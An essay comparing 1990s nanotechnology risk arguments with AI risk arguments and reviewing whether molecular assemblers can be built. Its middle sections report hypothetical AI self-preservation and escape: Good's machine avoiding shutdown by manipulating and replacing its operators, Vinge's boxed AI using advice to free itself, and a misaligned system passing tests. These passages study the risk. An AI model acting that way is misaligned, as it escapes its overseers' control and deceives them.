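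Yudkowsky had a partial answer, which was that waiting would also make AI more dangerous. Nanotechnology would supply computers so powerful that anyone could create an AI by brute force, without understanding it. (A year earlier, in *The Plan to Singularity*, he had called designing just such a brute-force AI the most effective way to prepare in case nanotechnology came first.)

Other extropians objected at the time. Billy Brown expected even a fairly specialised assembler to have more components than a space shuttle, so he thought design work would go slowly and no group would get far ahead. He also trusted a large community of near-equals more than any single all-powerful being. In a 1999 message, a critic compared hurrying the Singularity to using "a nuke against a riot".

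A recent post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, satirizes the whole argument. It multiplies 10^52 future lives by a 10^-40 chance of saving them, values each life at $3,000, and concludes that donors should spend $3 quadrillion on AI. This is a fair joke about tiny probabilities, but Yudkowsky thought extinction was likely, and his mistake was overconfidence in his forecast.

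*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) reports that the Singularity Institute later moved from trying to speed up advanced AI to working on its dangers, though it isn't clear exactly when.

### The two arguments side by side

Yudkowsky set out the mature case for AI risk in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a more recent version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than design them piece by piece, so the systems end up with goals nobody chose. They expect a superintelligence made this way to kill everyone, and they want an international ban on building one.

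Both arguments start from examples in nature. Living cells are full of molecular machines and human brains are intelligent, so physics allows both. Neither example shows how soon engineers could build their own version. The AI case is now much stronger on this point, because AI systems already do a great deal of skilled intellectual work, while nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

Both also hold that the technology is hard to stop. In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that the world's networked computers were already powerful enough for AI, so preventing it would require moving technology backwards and keeping it there forever. He later told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he didn't see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long. The ban he and Soares now propose is therefore a change of mind.

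Sandberg's survey of past bans gives them some support. Bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decisions. The biggest AI models need huge data centres, which are much easier to find than a tabletop assembler would be. But many people want AI, several governments would have to agree, and more efficient methods could reduce the equipment needed.

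The idea of tools that improve tools applies differently to nanotechnology and AI. An assembler can build more assemblers, which increases the number of machines without making any of them better. An AI that does AI research could produce a more capable successor, which could then do the research better. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and its speed depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

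In both cases the danger may also arrive before the defence. Bostrom thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide shield against it. In the draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) describes a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on what the first superintelligence is like, so a later defence would be useless. He also allows for an easier scenario, in which human institutions can reliably recognise friendly AIs and lend them power that people can take back.

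In both arguments, regulation is meant to provide time. Drexler and his colleagues wanted that time for building defensive machines, which engineers could test against sample replicators. AI researchers need it to learn how to give a system the goals they intend and how to check that they have succeeded. Checking is harder, because a capable system with the wrong goals may have a reason to pass the test.

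### Where the comparison fails

Drexler and his colleagues mainly feared that people would abuse nanotechnology. They could treat accidents as a separate problem because a replicator has no aims of its own. But training can give an AI abilities that nobody specified, and a system that pursues a goal may look for ways around whatever blocks it. A badly programmed superintelligence would act like an enemy even though nobody intended it to, and rules for sensible design offer much less protection against such a system.

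Not everyone accepts that AIs would have such goals. In a reply to Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice". This supports only part of the argument, since a system can lack kindness without having any goals.

The sealed assembler laboratory also fails to contain a persuasive AI, because it lets out information, which the AI would use to escape. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes two early versions of this point. In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine could avoid being switched off by recommending its own operators, suggesting that they be paid well, and later replacing them with robots. In 1993 Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would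 also free them.

### Older sources of the AI argument

The work of Good and Vinge is also evidence against the idea that the argument about AI came from Drexler's. Good wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that this would set off an "explosion" leading to utopia or to human extermination. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". His account contains most of the argument about AI, and he wrote it 27 years before *Engines of Creation*. Muehlhauser's timeline of such ideas up to 1993 includes nothing by Drexler, and Burden et al. trace a line from Alan Turing, Good and Vinge to Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

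Muehlhauser describes his timeline as incomplete, and *Engines* did discuss AI, so the book's absence from the timeline is inconclusive. Bostrom's references are better evidence, since the same paper cites Drexler on replicators but Moravec, Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, among others, on superintelligence.

The arguments about nanotechnology and AI may both trace back to the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines. In 1949 lectures that Muehlhauser quotes, von Neumann said that above a certain level of complexity such machines could build others more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive".

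Even the argument for hurrying to build AI has a precedent. Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten our existence but that we have little choice about building them, because a more capable culture is better at surviving deadly viruses and asteroids. Those dangers had no particular date, whereas Yudkowsky's deadline was the arrival of nanotechnology. He and Bostrom took mostly strategy from the nanotechnology debate, especially the concern with which technology comes first.

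### Whether an AI would need nanotechnology

Nanotechnology also remained in the AI argument as a way for an AI to gain physical power. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky suggests that a sufficiently powerful intelligence might need only a short time to develop molecular nanotechnology "or some other form of rapid infrastructure", so the argument does not depend on nanotechnology. In Good's 1970 account, for example, the machine gains power just by giving advice about staff.

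In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann discuss software as another route. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that exceeds human intelligence, and they expect such systems to find and exploit flaws in computers that people have failed to secure. They also warn that even an ordinary cyber attack on the American power grid could leave several states without electricity for months.

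An AI could be dangerous without assemblers, but it would probably have to act more slowly. Without a fast way to make its own equipment, it would depend on human factories and workers, perhaps for years, and people would have more chances to notice and stop it. If assemblers are impossible, a takeover within days is less plausible, but a gradual loss of control is just as plausible as before.

### What Peterson and Drexler came to think

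Peterson's paper with Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann appears to date from 2017, the year of its latest references. Peterson and her colleagues put the most advanced nanotechnology decades away and call the other risks they discuss more urgent. They worry more about abuse than about accidents, as in the 1991 book.

They disagree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about AI. They argue that building one superintelligence with the right goals would at best create a benevolent dictator, and that its designers would first have to settle questions philosophers have debated for thousands of years. They regard civilisation as already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies and machines that have different aims and mostly deal with one another voluntarily. In their view, new AIs should join it in large numbers, serving different owners and keeping one another in check. This requires computers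 secure enough to enforce the rules, and they admit that companies have been very slow to adopt secure designs.

Peterson and colleagues argue that anyone able to give the first AGI good goals should also be able to prevent it from taking over. This is a reasonable reply to someone who expects to control the AGI's goals, but it helps less if nobody can, because several AIs with unintended goals might restrain one another without protecting people. Peterson and colleagues also agree with Bostrom that a sudden leap in ability is more likely than gradual improvement, and a sudden leap leaves little time to set up a balance of power.

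Drexler moved in a similar direction in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that AI could reach superhuman ability as a large collection of services, each with a limited task. Some of these services would do AI research, so recursive self-improvement would happen across an industry rather than inside a single mind. The proposal resembles his limited assemblers of 1986, which would give people the products of nanotechnology without a general-purpose machine. It has a similar weakness, since someone can combine limited services into an agent that acts on its own. Developers now build such agents because customers want them.

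In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler argues that people expect an intelligent system to want to survive because evolution gave animals that drive, whereas training selects AI systems for doing useful tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training a system to succeed at hard tasks will itself produce stubborn goals. Researchers can at least look for such goals in existing AI systems.

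## Whether assemblers can be built, and how the forecasts held up

The sealed laboratories, the Foresight Guidelines and Yudkowsky's race to build AI first were all based on the assumption that engineers could eventually build an assembler. Nobody has built one. The best-known debate over whether one can be built was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms.

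### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley became interested in nanotechnology after reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991, and he gave the keynote speech at Foresight's conference in November 1997. In an interview there with Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he said that a robot building with atoms would need fingers that were smaller than the atoms and could let go of them, but that real fingers are made of atoms and so are too fat and too sticky. He also said that 10 or 20 atoms around a reaction usually matter and each can move in three directions, so a builder may have to control 60 separate motions. But with a catalyst or enzyme at the fingertip, he added, "I think you can do it".

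Smalley was blunter in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, his article in the September 2001 issue of Scientific American. Asked how soon we would see such robots, he answered "never". A bond between two atoms depends on the position of every atom nearby, so an arm that inserts one atom also disturbs its neighbours. Smalley reasoned that the robot would need another arm for each neighbour, and that so many arms could not fit around a reaction site about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. Hal Finney, who copied long extracts to the extropians' list that August, thought the article held nothing new for people who already knew Smalley's criticisms.

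This is a good argument against a machine that grips single atoms, but Drexler hadn't proposed one. Since 1981 he had proposed holding a reactive molecule and bringing it up to the workpiece in the right place. The atoms in the molecule hold on to one another, so they don't need fingers of their own. (The 1991 book does describe arms placing atoms, so the misreading is understandable.)

Freitas and Merkle replied in detail in 2004. Many reactions involve only two reactants, and one can sit on a surface while a single tip moves the other. Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope. If small molecules are too hard to place, chemists could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk and leave only the positioning to the machine. Cells do something similar. The ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins, joins ready-made amino acids in the order its instructions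 specify and releases them without difficulty.

Freitas and Merkle also pointed out that to prove assemblers impossible, a critic would have to rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. That refutes Smalley's claim that assemblers could "never" be built, but it doesn't provide a working design. The ribosome doesn't provide one either, since it makes only one family of molecules, and makes them in water.

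### The argument over water

In 2003 Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it on 1 December with three further letters, under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, neither have nor need "Smalley fingers".

Smalley agreed with Drexler that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but asked where the robot would get them, how it would detect damaged ones, and what liquid they would work in. He maintained that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, where nobody can make a silicon crystal, steel or titanium. He concluded that an assembler that used water could build little beyond "the meat and bone of biology", while one that didn't would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

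Drexler answered that his proposed factories would contain no liquid, enzymes or cells. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring the reactants together, whereas ordinary chemistry relies on random motion in a solvent. Groups of atoms next to the reaction site can reproduce some of the effects of a solvent, and keeping reactants apart until the right moment prevents most side reactions. He expected well-chosen reactions to run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

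Smalley called this "a pretend world where atoms go where you want". He wrote that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

I don't think the question about the solvent is decisive. It depends on the premise that anything as selective as an enzyme has to work in water, but chemists had been running some enzymes in organic solvents since the 1980s.

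Only the "very short list" objection survived. Drexler had a general reason to expect many usable reactions, as well as calculations in *Nanosystems*. But a factory that can make another factory needs reactions for making every part of its own machinery, including the tips that carry out the reactions. One missing step could stop it. The Foresight Institute treated Smalley's remarks about enzymes as a change of mind, though he had said much the same in 1997.

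Smalley ended by accusing Drexler's circle of scaring children. He had read 30 essays by Houston-area school students, and nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible. His concern about children has no bearing on the chemistry, but it may help explain why he argued that assemblers could never be built, rather than that they would not be built soon.

### What the reviewers found

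The closest thing to an official verdict is the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review of the US government's nanotechnology programme. Congress had asked whether self-assembly, in which molecules join up by themselves, could produce materials and devices. The committee answered that manufacturers were already using it to make both. It then chose to consider the harder question of whether anyone could build complex systems with molecular precision.

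Errors are a large part of the difficulty. If each of *n* steps fails with a small probability *p*, and nobody corrects the mistakes, the chance of a perfect product is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

The replicator in the 1991 book has a billion atoms. If one placement in a million goes wrong, the machine will contain about a thousand errors, and the chance of a perfect copy is practically zero. Manufacturers deal with errors by rejecting bad parts at each stage or by restricting how parts can move. Drexler's design relies heavily on restricted movement, with spare components to cover for failures.

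The committee agreed that Drexler's arguments used accepted science. But because nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps, it concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions an assembler could perform, or its error rate, speed and energy efficiency. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators, which would climb a cable into orbit. Rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison doesn't settle whether assemblers can be built.

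Richard Jones, a physicist who had read *Nanosystems* closely, was more pessimistic. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he found no obvious errors or violations of physical law in the book, but objected that many vital components were still "black boxes". He also doubted that scaled-down machinery would behave as expected at a size where surfaces stick together strongly and heat keeps everything in motion, especially outside a very cold vacuum. The proponents also disagreed about how to start. Drexler wanted to begin with soft, protein-like machines and work towards stiff ones, though nobody had explained how to make that transition, while Freitas and Merkle wanted to build diamond directly with a probe tip.

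In the comments under that post, Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, wrote that nobody had demonstrated any of the reaction steps in *Nanosystems* in the 15 years since 1990, when IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. This is more damaging than anything in Smalley's letters. But Moriarty also knew of no group that was trying, so it is hard to tell whether the steps don't work or nobody had worked on them.

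### Where the money went

Freitas and Merkle wrote in 2004 that the schedule for building assemblers depended far more on budgets than on technical difficulty. They had some reason to complain about funding. The word "nanotechnology" already had several meanings before the 1991 book. Whole Earth Review (1990) found a Cornell laboratory director using it for very fine chip-making, an MIT chemist for synthetic chemistry and Drexler for self-replicating robots. When the US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, with Smalley as a leading advocate, the money went mostly to work of the first two kinds.

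Politicians often had Drexler's kind of nanotechnology in mind. According to The New Atlantis, a House Democrat debating a bill to fund the initiative spoke of materials and devices "fashioned atom by atom". The bill became law as the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) two days after the exchange between Drexler and Smalley appeared. It ordered a study of self-assembly, but not of molecular manufacturing. A newsletter quoted in Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce* compared this to studying whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World*, written at about this time, states that no government-funded research was going into assemblers.

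Neglect by the US government can't be the whole explanation, though, because other governments and companies were free to try. *Unbounding the Future* (1991) predicted that they would, and argued that firms such as IBM and Du Pont were already on the path to nanotechnology for ordinary commercial reasons. In practice, commercial work led to better chips, drugs and materials, and there were few customers for the first steps towards an assembler. A handful of private projects, including one at Zyvex, have kept working towards atomic precision with probe tips.

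### Factories without free-roaming replicators

Meanwhile, Drexler was trying to eliminate the risk of grey goo. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology proposed a factory about the size of a desktop printer that would work on the same principle as the imaginary Desert Rose plant. The manufacturing is "exponential" because one factory could make the parts for another. The factory's tiny machines would be unable to move about, live off natural materials or mutate. Freitas and Merkle date Drexler's technical design for such a factory to 1991–1992.

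Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, argued that nobody has an incentive to do the difficult engineering a runaway replicator would need, because factories are simpler and more efficient. He wished he had described the factory sooner and chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo". But the 1991 book had predicted that someone would build a dangerous replicator out of spite, which requires no commercial incentive. Phoenix and Drexler did call for a ban on such machines.

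The factory also avoids some of the problems Jones raised, because its machinery could run in a sealed vacuum on purified chemicals, which is much easier than surviving outdoors. It would still need the same unproven reactions.

### The dated forecasts

*Unbounding the Future* forecast general-purpose assemblers in the early decades of this century, and its chapter on timing adds "perhaps in the first". The first two decades passed without one. On a generous reading, the forecast period extends into the 2030s, but nobody appears to be close to building one.

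John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, was bolder. He thought the revolution might happen within the 1990s, perhaps starting within five years, and he was plainly wrong. Even the older forecasts he cited for contrast, which ranged from 20 to 50 years, were too early at the short end. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle forecast a first assembler in 2015–2019, which was also too early. They took the 45 years between the first hand-operated mechanical replicator and the first automatic one, and added them to the dates of some early experiments in assembling amoebas from parts.

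Patrick Arnett of IBM expected transistors to reach the atomic scale in about 2020 if they kept shrinking at the same rate. Chip-makers were selling "5-nanometre" chips by then, but that number is a trade name, and neighbouring transistors were still roughly 50 nanometres apart. The National Research Council had assumed a slower rate, with dimensions halving every five years, which put atomic-scale chip-making in the mid-2040s.

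William DeGrado, a protein chemist at Du Pont, made the most modest and the best forecast. He said protein design would let people "think about designing molecular devices" within five to ten years. Chemists soon built such devices, though not from proteins. In 1991 Fraser Stoddart made a molecular ring that shuttles along an axle, and in 1999 Ben Feringa made a light-driven rotary motor. They shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Jean-Pierre Sauvage.

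"Unbounding the Future" also expected a great deal from Japan, citing more teamwork between disciplines and more interest in engineering than in the United States. Japanese scientists did do outstanding work. Sumio Iijima described carbon nanotubes two months after the book came out, and Susumu Kitagawa shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for porous materials built from metal ions and organic molecules. But Japan never took the lead in molecular manufacturing, because no such industry has developed anywhere.

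The book was half right about terrorism. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo counts against the book's reassurance about nerve gas. But the group killed about 13 people despite having trained chemists, plenty of money and its own sarin plant, which supports the book's view that difficult technologies are more dangerous in the hands of governments than of terrorists. Nobody has been able to test the forecast on nanotechnology itself.

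The main forecast failed partly because of its reasoning about delay. "Unbounding the Future" acknowledged that projects usually run late, but argued that with many teams on many paths, the winner would be faster than the average. This argument works if the paths have separate obstacles, but most of them shared one: the step from soft molecules that assemble themselves to stiff machinery that puts molecules where an engineer wants them. Also, most of the teams weren't trying to build an assembler.

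### What arrived instead

Molecular engineering has made great progress without assemblers. *Unbounding the Future* pointed out in 1991 that chemists could design a new protein without first solving the harder problem of predicting how natural ones fold. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. DNA has become a building material too. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed how to fold a long strand into almost any flat shape by adding short strands that act as staples.

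Researchers have since used AI to design molecules as well as predict their structures. In 2025 Baker's group reported enzymes designed from scratch with AI, and researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported 16 working viruses with genomes written by an AI model. These viruses are replicators not found in nature, but they can copy themselves only inside bacteria.

Perhaps the closest thing to an assembler is a molecule that David Leigh's group in Manchester described in 2013. A ring travels along a track, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them. The molecule is very slow and uses up its track. Like the proteins and the DNA, it works in liquid, so it resembles the soft machines that Jones had in mind more than a factory with conveyors. It could still be an early step on Drexler's preferred route.

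AI might shorten that route. In about 2022, a researcher who had worked at Bostrom's institute guessed that advanced nanotechnology had a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The chance of it arriving by 2040 with such AI's help was a separate product:

16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (the technology is feasible) × 40% (it follows by 2040) ≈ 3%

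The researcher called these numbers very unstable, and the 16% factor now looks much too low. Raising it to 80% and leaving the other two factors unchanged gives an overall estimate of 16%. Those two are still guesses, and better software doesn't settle either of them. The National Research Council's committee pointed out that showing on a computer that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to build it.
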